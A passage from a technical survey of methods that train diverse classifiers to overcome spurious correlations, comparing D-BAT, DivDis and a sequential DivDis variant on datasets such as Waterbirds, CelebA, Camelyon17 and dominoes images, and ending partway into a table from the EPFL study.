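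What happens on the other inputs depends on $\alpha$. An analysis by Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, gives the answer for a fully certain first model. At an input with probability $P_{\text{source}}$ in the source data and $P_{\text{target}}$ in the target data, the best probability for the second model to give the source label is

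$$p = \frac{P_{\text{source}}}{P_{\text{source}} + \alpha\,P_{\text{target}}}.$$

For (1, 1) this equals $1/(1 + \alpha/3)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the second model gives the correct label a probability of 0.75 instead of 1, and it switches to the wrong label only if $\alpha$ exceeds 3. For a mix rate $r$, it switches when $\alpha(1-r)$ exceeds 1. With moderate penalties, the second model therefore still predicts the labels stated in the theorem, but it is less confident about familiar inputs. The D-BAT experiments used values of $\alpha$ from 1 down to 0.000001.

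Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, studied the same conflict in Rosenfeld and Garg's error forecasts. When source and target data overlapped heavily, the critic began to disagree with the classifier even on source data. Mishra and Liu therefore train another classifier to tell the two datasets apart, and multiply each target example's penalty by its estimated probability of coming from the target data. In the theorem's setting, with equally many examples from each dataset, the penalty would keep its full weight on (1, 0) and (0, 1) but fall to a quarter on (0, 0) and (1, 1). The change reduced the average forecasting error from 15 to 12 percentage points, but the share of forecasts that held as limits also fell, from 99% to 93%. Mishra and Liu did not use the weighting to train a more accurate second model. The weighting would also do little if the target photographs differed visibly in style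 from the source photographs, since each would keep nearly its full weight.

### Results on six datasets

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on three datasets with a complete spurious correlation and three that were not built to have one. They trained two models each time and reported the test accuracy of the better one. In one set of experiments, the unlabelled target data came from the same distribution as the test data. In another, it came from a different source: other digits for Colored MNIST, other kinds of clothing or object for the dominoes, another hospital for Camelyon17, and artworks for Office-Home.

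| Dataset | ERM → D-BAT, target data like the test data | ERM → D-BAT, target data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 12.3% → 90.2% | 27.1% → 90.1% |
| Dominoes with clothing | 52.9% → 94.8% | 52.9% → 89.0% |
| Dominoes with vehicles | 50.0% → 73.3% | 50.0% → 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% → 88.7% | not tested |
| Office-Home | 50.4% → 51.1% | 51.7% → 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% → 93.1% | 80.3% → 88.8% |

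The better model was the one with the higher accuracy on labelled validation data. In the three built datasets, the spurious feature was random in both the validation and test data. For Waterbirds, the validation images split each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds; for Office-Home, they were real-world photographs like the test images; and for Camelyon17, they came from a hospital outside the training set. Every choice therefore used labels from outside the source distribution, and far more of them than the 16 that Lee and colleagues typically used. For the three natural datasets, the researchers also used validation accuracy to set $\alpha$. The results therefore show what D-BAT can achieve when plenty of such labels are available for model selection but not for training.

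D-BAT's gains on the constructed datasets are large, and ERM's results there are close to guessing. These datasets also suit the method best, because the first model relies on the simple feature alone. The simple and core features conflict on about 90% of the Colored MNIST target images, where each digit is randomly given one of ten colours, and on half the dominoes. The lower result for vehicles fits the evidence that they are much harder to learn than clothing with ordinary training. Even so, the 73.3% result shows that the penalty can lead a network to learn part of a core feature that ERM had left unused.

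On Waterbirds, D-BAT improves average accuracy by 2.7 points. The paper does not report worst-group accuracy, so it is unclear whether the gain came from birds on unusual backgrounds. Fully trained networks tend to use both the bird and the background on this dataset, which leaves D-BAT less to correct. Benoit and colleagues later found that D-BAT's results depend strongly on the mix rate, and Daniels and colleagues reran it on Waterbirds alongside ACE.

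The Office-Home difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Camelyon17 has the largest gain among the natural datasets, 12.8 points, but the penalty weight there was only 0.000001. At that weight, an unlabelled image affects the second model's score at most about a millionth as strongly as a badly misclassified labelled image. The penalty could still matter once the source loss has almost vanished, or where the source data don't constrain the network. Chen and colleagues also found, by refitting the last layer, that an ERM network already contains most of the features it needs for this task, so a small change in the weights on those features might be enough. Even so, it is hard to explain how a penalty this weak produced a 12.8-point gain.

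A user without labels for choosing between the two models could average their predictions. The average scored 87.5% on Waterbirds and 91.9% on Camelyon17, slightly below the better single model. On the constructed datasets, the first model performs close to chance, and Pagliardini and colleagues did not report averages that included it.

### Disagreeing by recognising the target data

As in the earlier example of the sharper photographs, the second model can contradict the first just by recognising target images. Rosenfeld and Garg show how closely disagreement is related to telling the two datasets apart. Suppose two models disagree on 2% of the source data and 90% of the target data. If we guess that an image is from the target data when the models disagree and from the source data when they agree, we are right for 98% of source images and 90% of target images, or 94% on average. In general,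 if $\Delta$ is the rate of disagreement on the target data minus the rate on the source data, the average accuracy is $(1+\Delta)/2$.

Disagreement between the two models unavoidably gives some information about which dataset an image came from. A bird classifier and a background classifier disagree only about birds on unusual backgrounds, and if bird and background are perfectly correlated in the source data, such images occur only in the target data. At a mix rate of 50%, guessing the dataset from whether these two classifiers disagree is right 75% of the time. Disagreement well above the mix rate would suggest that the second model has learned something else, but the mix rate is usually unknown.

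A failure for D-BAT can be useful for detecting distribution shift, a change between the training data and the data that a classifier meets in use. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) train classifiers to agree with a deployed model on its training data and disagree with it on a small batch of new data. They then do the same with fresh batches from the original distribution. Their test, called the Detectron, raises an alarm if disagreement on the new batch is unusually high by comparison. On Camelyon17, with only ten images from another hospital, it detected the shift in 97% of trials at a false alarm rate of 5%, compared with 42% for the best competing test.

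So a network can easily learn to contradict another on images from a new hospital, but it may do so by recognising the hospital's staining and scanners rather than by learning a medically relevant feature. Ginsberg and colleagues also found that, with enough training, their classifiers contradicted the original model on nearly all the images in a batch of 100, even when the images came from the original distribution. A classifier can do this by memorising the batch, so a high rate of disagreement on the batch it was trained on is not evidence that it has learned a new feature.

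The order in which networks learn can help confine their disagreement to unfamiliar data. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, looked for images of unfamiliar classes in an unlabelled collection that also contained familiar ones. They gave every unlabelled image the same arbitrary label, fine-tuned a classifier on these images together with the correctly labelled source data, and repeated this with a different label for each new classifier. The networks learned the arbitrary label for unfamiliar images first and for familiar ones much later. Stopping training when validation accuracy peaked therefore produced classifiers that disagreed mainly about the unfamiliar images.

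In one test, five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were familiar and five were new. A randomly chosen new image had a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen familiar one 89% of the time, compared with 80% for an ordinary ensemble. If D-BAT behaves similarly on Waterbirds, stopping early would keep the second model's answer correct for a gull over the sea but let its answer change for a gull in a forest. Early stopping would not prevent the second model from treating every target image as unfamiliar when the target photographs differ in style from the training ones.

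D-BAT's own results are consistent with this weakness. When the unlabelled dominoes showed frogs or cats in their lower halves instead of cars and trucks, the intended rule had no correct answer for them. The penalty could only push the second model away from the digit rule, and the model could disagree most reliably by reversing that rule whenever no vehicle was present. Accuracy on cars and trucks fell from 73.3% to 58.0%. Accuracy fell much less in the clothing version, perhaps because shirts and pullovers share shapes with coats and dresses. D-BAT hardly helped on Office-Home, where the source and target pictures differ visibly in style, although the absence of a strong spurious feature would explain that equally well.

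Pagliardini and colleagues deal with the problem mainly through $\alpha$. They found that larger networks need smaller values, which they attribute to these networks' greater capacity to find shortcuts for disagreeing. A weaker penalty reduces the gain from such shortcuts but also weakens the push towards the core feature. The user then needs labelled validation data to choose $\alpha$, because the amount of disagreement on unlabelled data doesn't show whether it comes from a shortcut or from the core feature.

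How the models come to disagree matters less for estimating uncertainty. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four models on five CIFAR-10 classes, using the other five as unlabelled data, then tested them on images from CIFAR-100, a collection with different classes. Ordinary ensembles often gave their predicted class a probability above 0.9, whereas D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 0.7 and lost less than one point of accuracy on the original task. Models that merely recognised unfamiliar images and gave conflicting answers could produce the same result.

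### Can the loss be small while the models still agree?

Rosenfeld and Garg argue that earlier disagreement losses, including D-BAT's, can be small even when the two classifiers choose the same class. If the first model is certain of class $y$, D-BAT's loss is $-\log(1 - p_2(y))$. With two classes, the second model chooses $y$ only if $p_2(y)$ is at least 0.5, so the loss when they agree is at least 0.69. With ten classes, $y$ can have the highest probability with only slightly more than 0.1, and the loss is then about 0.11.

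They propose the disagreement logistic loss instead. Let $s_c$ be the second model's score for class $c$, before conversion into probabilities, and $K$ the number of classes. The loss is

$$\ell_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{\log 2}\,\log\!\left(1 + \exp\Big(s_y - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \ne y} s_c\Big)\right).$$

If $y$ has the highest score, the exponent cannot be negative, so the loss is at least 1 whenever the models agree. The loss is also convex in the scores, so they cannot get stuck in a flat region or false minimum.

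This loss has a weakness of its own, because it compares $s_y$ with the *average* of the other scores. A model can disagree confidently by giving one other class a high score and all the rest low ones, and the low scores then drag the average down. Both problems appear in a ten-class example in which the first model is certain of $y$:

| Second model's scores | Do the models agree? | D-BAT's loss | Disagreement logistic loss |
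|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ barely ahead of nine equal scores | Yes | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 0 for $y$, 3 for one other class, −3 for the other eight | No | 0.05 | 3.50 |

In the second row, the model gives $y$ a probability below 5%, yet the disagreement logistic loss is more than three times its value when the models agree.

Marchant and colleagues prove that this matters when source and target data overlap. With more than two classes, minimising the source loss plus the disagreement logistic loss can fail to maximise disagreement on target data relative to source data, even with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. With ten classes and equal weights, the minimum leaves the models in agreement on some inputs that are up to 1.8 times as common in the target data as in the source data, although disagreeing on them would be better. They propose $-\log(1-p_2(y))$ instead and prove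 that it avoids this problem. Rosenfeld and Garg had already written down the same expression for D-BAT, though Marchant and colleagues present it as a new loss.

The experiments conflict as well. Rosenfeld and Garg found that their loss produced slightly but statistically significantly more disagreement on average than D-BAT's. Marchant and colleagues reran the experiments with the same code and found that $-\log(1-p_2(y))$ produced more disagreement in almost 80% of 130 combinations of dataset and model. Both groups measured disagreement, not the second model's accuracy, and a loss might produce more disagreement simply by better exploiting differences in style.

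The dispute has limited importance for D-BAT's published results. When there are two classes and the first model is certain of its predictions, the losses differ only by a constant factor. Four of the six datasets have two classes. The other two are Office-Home, where D-BAT made little difference, and Colored MNIST, where its original loss raised accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2%.

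## DivDis: classifiers whose answers are statistically independent

D-BAT penalises agreement on each image separately, whereas DivDis compares the classifiers' answers across a batch of target images. Under DivDis, two classifiers can agree on any one image, as long as one classifier's answers don't help predict the other's across the batch.

### One network with several heads

Lee and colleagues train a single network with several heads. The shared part of the network extracts features from the input, and each head is a separate final layer that turns these features into an answer. Most of the experiments use two heads. Each training step has four parts:

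1. Draw a batch of labelled source examples and a batch of unlabelled target examples.
2. Calculate each head's ordinary loss on the source labels.
3. On the target batch, calculate the mutual information between each pair of heads, and the gap between each head's label proportions and a prior that the user sets in advance.
4. Adjust the whole network to lower a weighted sum of these quantities.

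Writing $f_i$ for head $i$, the sum is

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{source}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}(\hat p_i \,\|\, p_0).$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, $\hat p_i$ gives head $i$'s label proportions on the target data, and $p_0$ is the prior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they match. Lee and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 10 in most image experiments and to 1,000 for the sentence pairs of MultiNLI.

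A DivDis training step takes about twice as much computation as an ERM step because the network processes two batches. Extra heads add little computation, whereas D-BAT needs another round of training for each new model.

On a toy problem with points in a plane, both heads first learned roughly the boundary that ERM finds, a diagonal that uses both coordinates. After about 100 steps, the mutual information began to fall, and the heads diverged until each relied on a different coordinate. Unlike D-BAT, DivDis can change every head during training, so it can end with no head that keeps the ERM solution.

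### Agreement, contradiction and independence

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For the answers of two heads it is

$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p_1(a)\,p_2(b)},$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of target examples on which the first head answers $a$ and the second answers $b$. The denominator is the share to expect if the answers were unrelated. Because the heads output probabilities, the training code estimates $p(a,b)$ by multiplying the two heads' probabilities for each example and averaging over the batch.

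Suppose that each head answers "waterbird" for half the target images. There are four combinations of answers:

| How often the heads disagree | Both "waterbird" | Only the first "waterbird" | Only the second "waterbird" | Both "landbird" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| On a random quarter | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0.13 |
| On a random half | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
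| On a random three-quarters | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0.13 |
| Always | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

If the answers were unrelated, every combination would have a share of 1/4. When the heads always agree, two combinations have a share of 1/2 each and contribute $\tfrac12 \ln\frac{1/2}{1/4} = \tfrac12 \ln 2$ each, for a total of ln 2. The calculation is the same when they always disagree, because one head's answer still determines the other's. A head that reverses the other's answers would satisfy D-BAT's penalty perfectly, but it gets the highest possible penalty from DivDis.

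Waterbirds suits this objective very well. Lee and colleagues use its validation images as target data, and these include 467 landbirds on land, 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023, *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*). A bird classifier and a background classifier would therefore give almost perfectly independent answers, so the intended pair of heads would incur almost no penalty.

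With other target data, the intended pair of heads can incur a large penalty. When labels are balanced, a bird head and a background head have a mutual information of only 0.02 at a mix rate of 40%, but 0.37 at 10%, and the penalty then pushes at least one of them away from its feature. Benoit and colleagues later confirmed that DivDis works best near a mix rate of 50%.

As with D-BAT, the penalty doesn't single out the bird: even a head that answers at random on target images satisfies it.

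### Why label proportions need their own term

A head can also reach zero mutual information by giving every target image the same answer, because a constant answer carries no information about the other head's answers. The last term of the objective discourages this. In Waterbirds-CC, 76.8% of the source images show landbirds. With these proportions as the prior, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.768) = 0.26$ for a head that always answers "landbird" and 1.46 for one that always answers "waterbird".

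The term constrains only the proportions, so a head can satisfy it by giving every target image a 76.8% probability of showing a landbird. This matches the prior exactly and makes the head independent of any other head, so both penalties vanish. The source loss prevents this solution because it requires confident answers on source images, and target images resemble them. If the network can easily tell source images from target images, it can be confident on the first and still give the constant answer on the second. D-BAT has a similar weakness.

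The extra term helped only a little. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.5% on Waterbirds-CC and from 71.5% to 67.6% on MultiNLI-CC, but rose slightly on two CelebA tasks. These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs. The prior doesn't have to be accurate, since setting it to 0.1 on the original Waterbirds still gave a worst-group accuracy close to 80%.

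### Results with a complete correlation

The main tests use the CC versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, with the original validation examples, without labels, as target data. The CelebA versions do not use hair colour. In CelebA-CC-1 the label is whether the person's mouth is slightly open and the spurious feature is lipstick; in CelebA-CC-2 the label is "attractive" and the spurious feature is a smile. DivDis trained two heads and chose one with 16 target labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

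| Task | Guessing | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 50.0% | 7.0% | 26.5% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA-CC-1 | 50.0% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA-CC-2 | 50.0% | 41.1% | 59.8% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| MultiNLI-CC | 33.3% | 22.8% | 40.5% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

Sagawa and colleagues' Group DRO concentrates training on the labelled group with the highest loss. JTT ("just train twice") gives extra weight to source examples that a first model got wrong. Both methods depend on exceptions to the spurious correlation in the source data, and neither uses the target images. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that both were therefore bound to perform poorly here.

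When the researchers trained two networks independently and used target labels to choose between them, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC was only 36.0%, compared with 82.4% for DivDis. Almost all of the gain therefore comes from training the heads to differ, rather than from having two classifiers to choose between.

They also compared DivDis with two methods that train on the target labels. One added the labelled examples to the source data, and the other used them to refit the last layer of an ERM network, as Kirichenko and colleagues do. On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis did better with four labels than either method did with 128. But DivDis also had the unlabelled target images, about 1,200 of them for Waterbirds, half with mismatched backgrounds. The result shows how few labels are enough when such images are plentiful, but not how DivDis would do with the same data as the other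 methods.

On the dominoes with vehicles, DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy while ERM, JTT and Group DRO stayed at 50%. The advantage shrank as the researchers put exceptions back into the source data.

A task with four features better shows how far the method can overcome simplicity bias. Each image combined a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a CIFAR-10 picture, all of which predicted the label. With four heads, the best accuracy on each feature was 99.4% for digits, 75.1% for house numbers, 66.1% for clothing and 53.4% for CIFAR-10 pictures. Between them, the heads learned several features, but they barely recovered the hardest, the CIFAR-10 pictures, for which guessing gives 50% and the paper's upper bound is 68.7%.

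DivDis also failed on one of its four CelebA tasks, in which the label is wavy hair and the spurious feature is high cheekbones. Its worst-group accuracy was 67.1%, compared with 71.9% for ERM and 83.7% for Group DRO. ERM evidently already relied a good deal on the hair. A sequential method would have kept that classifier as a candidate, but DivDis changed both heads. The penalty would be especially harmful if wavy hair and high cheekbones tend to occur together in the target photographs, because correct classifiers for the two features would then not be independent.

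### Milder and natural correlations

On the original Waterbirds, which has exceptions in the source data, the comparison between JTT and DivDis depends on how the researchers choose the training settings. When they used group labels to choose them, JTT had a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% and DivDis 85.6%. When they used only average accuracy on labelled target data, JTT fell to 62.5% and DivDis to 81.0%. On the original CelebA task, DivDis reached 55.0% either way, while JTT reached 81.1% with group labels and 40.6% without. LaBonte and colleagues accordingly describe D-BAT and DivDis as methods for complete correlations and say they underperform in milder cases.

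Lee and colleagues suggest that labelled source data alone may be enough to choose the settings. Across a grid of values for $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on Waterbirds, source accuracy rose and fell with worst-group accuracy on the target data. But they used the version of Waterbirds in which the correlation between bird and background has exceptions, so a classifier that relies on the background loses some source accuracy. When the correlation is complete, such a classifier loses none, and source accuracy can only rule out settings under which training fails altogether.

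To test DivDis on the chest X-rays, Lee and colleagues assembled target data in which half the patients had a drain, a treatment for a collapsed lung and the spurious feature here. They report the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a healthy one. For patients without a drain, it rose from 0.717 with ERM to 0.737 with DivDis, and for patients with one, it fell from 0.904 to 0.902. DivDis narrowed the gap slightly, but the classifier still recognised the disease far better in patients who were already being treated.

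The gain was larger on Camelyon17, where DivDis reached 90.4%, against 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also use unlabelled target data. The unlabelled collection has about 600,000 images, so the method can handle large datasets. But nobody knows which features the two heads separated.

### Choosing a head

For disambiguation, Lee and colleagues label the target images on which the heads' predictions differ most in total, as measured by $\sum_{i \neq j}|f_i(x) - f_j(x)|$. On the dominoes, one label was enough, while choosing images at random took up to 32 labels.

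With two classes, exactly one head is right whenever two heads disagree, so each label on a disagreement favors one of them. If the better head is right on 80% of the disagreements, 15 labels chosen at random among them identify it 99.6% of the time. If it is right on only 60%, the figure drops to 79%. A score of 15 to 1 suggests that one head has found the intended rule, while 9 to 7 suggests that neither has.

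For labels drawn at random from all the target data, Lee and colleagues prove that

$$m = \frac{2\,(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels are enough to pick the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. For a perfect bird head, a background head that is wrong half the time, and a 5% risk of choosing wrongly, this gives 36 labels. For a gap of ten percentage points it gives 877, although choosing wrongly then costs less.

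Random labelling has the practical advantage that a user can collect the labels before training. With ranked images, someone who can label the target data correctly has to be available after training, which for tumour images means a pathologist.

A person who knows the task can also choose a head without target labels, by looking at a single source image with Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. For dominoes, Grad-CAM showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. This works when the features occupy different places in the image, and would be much harder if, say, an object's shape were the core feature and its texture the spurious one.

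All three procedures select one of the existing heads. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces HyRe, which takes a weighted average of the heads. Each head's weight is proportional to $e^{-k}$, where $k$ is its number of mistakes on the labelled examples, so three extra mistakes reduce the weight to a twentieth. The paper tests HyRe with 100 heads on a reward model, which scores chatbot answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Equal weights gave 87.1% accuracy on a standard benchmark, and HyRe raised this to 89.7% using ten labelled examples from each of the benchmark's component datasets. This was less than half of the possible gain, since the best possible weights would have given 93.1%.

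On four datasets with natural distribution shifts, including CivilComments, HyRe did no better than weighting its heads equally. The suggested explanation is that the heads could not express the behaviour these shifts required. Unlike DivDis, HyRe doesn't train its heads to disagree on target data, so the result is only indirect evidence about DivDis.

### Does disagreement find the right images to label?

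Active learning methods choose which examples to label, usually by uncertainty sampling, which selects the examples on which the current classifier is least confident. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, argue that this fails when the classifier relies on a spurious feature. For example, a classifier that relies on the background confidently misclassifies a gull in a forest. Uncertainty sampling therefore skips that image, whose label would correct the classifier, and selects one with an ambiguous background, such as a muddy shore.

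They tested this on a version of Colored MNIST in which 10% of the unlabelled images broke the correlation. Uncertainty sampling needed about 350 labels to reach 60% worst-group accuracy and never reached 80%. Their method averages uncertainty over each source of images, such as a camera or a hospital, and requests labels from the most uncertain source. It needed 67 labels to reach 60% and 427 to reach 80%.

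*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) had found nearly the opposite. On Waterbirds, uncertainty sampling with a pretrained network picked out birds on unusual backgrounds and needed a fifth as many labels as random sampling. Without pretraining there was no benefit. Pretraining can't explain the conflict, since Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues also used a pretrained network. Much of the conflict comes from the standard of comparison. In the Colored MNIST test, uncertainty sampling also did better than random sampling, which never reached 60%. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues also prove that a simple linear model is more uncertain about the exceptions on average. "Fails" is therefore too strong, but the uncertainty of a single image is a weak guide, and it gets worse the more the classifier relies on the spurious feature.

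Disagreement between heads can avoid the problem. If one head has learned the bird and the other the background, they give confident but opposite answers for the gull in the forest, and the image goes to the top of the list. This depends on the heads having learned different features. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues also tried a score based on disagreement among variants of one network, made by randomly switching off some of its units, and it too did worse than their method. These variants probably all rely on the spurious feature, in which case they would all confidently give the same wrong answer.

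LaBonte and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that disagreement can find examples from the worst groups. They compared a fully trained ERM network with a copy from earlier in training, labelled the held-out examples on which the two differed most, and used these to adjust the last layer. The worst groups made up a larger share of the selected examples than of the held-out data. With as few as 20 labels, this approach came close to the accuracy of refitting with full group labels. Its worst-group accuracy was modestly higher than that from labelling random examples on Waterbirds (93.0% against 91.1%) and MultiNLI (70.7% against 65.0%), but slightly lower on CivilComments (79.1% against 80.5%).

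Labelling a random sample of images works well on Waterbirds partly because half the held-out images have mismatched backgrounds. At a mix rate of 5%, a random sample of 16 would contain no mismatched images 44% of the time, and ranking by disagreement would matter much more. But DivDis is also less likely to produce a bird head and a background head at that mix rate.

Ranking images by disagreement misses the mistakes that both heads share. If both give the same wrong answer, they agree, so the image never comes up for labelling. Sixteen labels can show which head is better on the disputed images, but both may still be wrong on many of the others. To detect these shared mistakes, a user also has to label some randomly chosen target images.

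## The EPFL study: changing the unlabelled data, the architecture and the pretraining

D-BAT and DivDis use different penalties, D-BAT trains its models in sequence while DivDis trains its heads together, and the original papers used different datasets and settings. Benoit and colleagues, most of them at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), ran both methods from their published code and varied the target data, the network and the number of models separately. They also wrote a sequential version of DivDis, called DivDis-Seq, which keeps an ERM classifier as its first model and trains a second one to be statistically independent of it. Comparing DivDis-Seq with D-BAT isolates the effect of the penalty.

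### A task in four quadrants

The study begins with points in a square, where $x_1$ runs from −1 to 1 from left to right and $x_2$ runs from −1 to 1 from bottom to top. The true rule puts a point in class 1 if it lies in the right half, while the spurious rule does so if it lies in the lower half.

The source data fill only two quadrants, the upper left (class 0) and the lower right (class 1), and both rules label these correctly. The rules disagree in the other two quadrants. The true rule gives class 1 in the upper right and class 0 in the lower left, and the spurious rule gives the reverse. Target data with a mix rate of 1 come only from the quadrants where the rules disagree, and target data with a mix rate of 0.5 cover the whole square evenly.

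Each classifier has a straight boundary through the centre. The boundary is horizontal for the spurious rule and vertical for the true rule. As it turns anticlockwise from horizontal to vertical, it passes through the upper right and lower left quadrants, which contain no source data, so every position in this quarter turn fits all the labels. If it turns further, it cuts into the labelled quadrants. After half a turn in total, it is horizontal again, but with the classes reversed.

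Proposition 1 describes which second model each method learns if the first model follows the spurious rule. At a mix rate of 1, D-BAT trains the second model to contradict the first on every target point, which means predicting class 1 throughout the upper right quadrant and class 0 throughout the lower left. Every boundary from the vertical to the reversed horizontal does this, but only the vertical one also fits the source labels, so D-BAT learns the true rule. At the same mix rate, DivDis-Seq trains the second model to agree with the first on half the target points. The diagonal boundary achieves this by cutting both quadrants in half, so DivDis-Seq learns that boundary and relies on both coordinates.

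At a mix rate of 0.5, the true rule agrees with the spurious rule on exactly half the target points, and DivDis-Seq finds it. For mix rates in between, simple geometry gives the answer. Benoit and colleagues lower the mix rate by extending the target data from the upper right into the upper left, and symmetrically at the bottom. If the upper right quadrant has an area of 1, the target data in the top half cover an area of $1/r$, and the second model has to agree with the first on half of that. The part in the upper left, with an area of $1/r - 1$, already agrees because the source labels require it. The rest has to come from a triangle in the upper right with an area of

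$$\frac{1}{2r} - \left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right) = 1 - \frac{1}{2r}.$$

A boundary tilted by an angle $\theta$ from the vertical cuts off a triangle with an area of $\tfrac12\tan\theta$, so $\tan\theta = 2 - 1/r$. The points in this triangle and its counterpart in the lower left get the wrong label, which gives the accuracy over the whole square:

| Mix rate | D-BAT's second model, according to the proof | Accuracy | DivDis-Seq's second model | Accuracy |
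|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True rule | 100% | 45° from the true boundary | 75% |
| 0.75 | Spurious rule reversed | 50% | 34° from the true boundary | 83% |
| 0.5 | Spurious rule reversed | 50% | True rule | 100% |

### How the penalty can outweigh the labels

D-BAT chooses the reversed spurious rule even though its objective includes a source loss and the rule gets every source point wrong. The proof in the study's Appendix A assumes that both models are completely certain of their answers. At a mix rate of 0.5, a quarter of the target points lie in the upper left, where the first model is certain of class 0. If the second model is also certain of class 0 there, D-BAT's loss is infinite. The only straight boundary that avoids an infinite penalty is the one that contradicts the first model everywhere. Benoit and colleagues conclude that D-BAT chooses this boundary whatever the source loss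 and penalty weight $\alpha$.

That conclusion requires errors on the source data to have a finite loss. Under the usual logarithmic loss, a completely certain wrong answer on a labelled point has infinite loss too, so the comparison is undefined. It becomes defined if the models are less than certain. A flexible second model at a mix rate of 0.5 then stops fitting the source labels only if $\alpha$ exceeds 2, by the same calculation as for D-BAT's two binary features. Benoit and colleagues acknowledge that in practice $\alpha$ has to be large enough for the reversal to happen.

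When the researchers trained linear classifiers on 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points, D-BAT's boundary turned gradually from the true rule towards the reversed one as the mix rate fell. The proof implies a more abrupt failure. Any target data in the labelled quadrants, however little, would make the penalty infinite, so the second model should jump to the reversed rule as soon as the mix rate drops below 1. When the researchers repeated the test with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a fully connected network whose boundary can bend, D-BAT found the true rule only at a mix rate of 1 and misclassified source points at 0.75 and 0.5. DivDis-Seq never had to contradict the labels, because at mix rates between 0.5 and 1 some classifier always satisfies both terms of its loss.

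There is no proof for the original DivDis, in which both heads change during training. In the experiments, it recovered both rules at a mix rate of 0.5 but did not find the true rule at a mix rate of 1.

### The same sweep on images

For a more realistic test, the researchers used the dominoes images, both with vehicles and with clothing. The digit matched the label in every source image, and they varied how often it matched in the target data. They trained LeNet, a small early image network, and tested it on images in which the digit and the object were unrelated.

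The best mix rates were the same as in the square. D-BAT did best when every target image contradicted the digit rule, and both versions of DivDis did best when half contradicted it. A method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy away from its best mix rate. All the methods got steadily worse as the mix rate fell below 0.5, because the target data increasingly resembled the source data. Daniels and colleagues later found the same two best mix rates in a sweep over six datasets.

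The main sweep deliberately used high penalty weights, 5 for D-BAT and 50 for DivDis. Lowering the weight did not improve D-BAT's results, even though by the same calculation the penalty outweighs the labels at any mix rate below 0.8 when $\alpha = 5$. Larger weights generally gave better accuracy, and choosing the best weight separately for each mix rate, using labelled validation images, left the pattern unchanged. The calculation treats every image separately, whereas a network generalises from one image to another. A penalty too weak to override the source labels is probably also too weak to make the network learn about cars and trucks.

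On CelebA photographs the effect was much smaller. Here the label is hair colour, and gender matches it completely in the source data. The figures are average accuracies:

| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again does best at its predicted mix rate, but the difference between mix rates of 0.5 and 1 is less than two points. At a mix rate of 1, where D-BAT should have the advantage, DivDis-Seq does just as well. On this dataset, having some target images that break the correlation matters more than their exact proportion. Average accuracy may also hide a larger effect on the worst group, whose accuracy Benoit and colleagues do not report here.

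The EPFL researchers recommend collecting target data with a suitable mix rate. This is hard to do for D-BAT, because only someone who already knew which birds were which could collect photographs with every waterbird on land and every landbird on water, and that person could simply label the photographs. Spurious correlations also tend to weaken in new data more often than they reverse, so mix rates of 0.5 or less are probably more common. The researchers also suggest blending the two penalties according to an estimate of the mix rate, but such an estimate may not be available.

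### Ten choices of network and pretraining

A second set of experiments kept the data fixed and changed the network. Benoit and colleagues compared ResNet50 with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. They trained each network from scratch and after several kinds of pretraining on ImageNet. Pretraining can be supervised, where the network learns ImageNet's labels, or self-supervised, where it learns from the images alone. For example, a masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in hidden patches.

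Six of the ten combinations include the best and second-best results for both methods. The Waterbirds-CC figures are worst-group accuracies and the Office-Home figures are average accuracies. The D-BAT figures are for the second model, and the DivDis figures are for the better head.

| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis |
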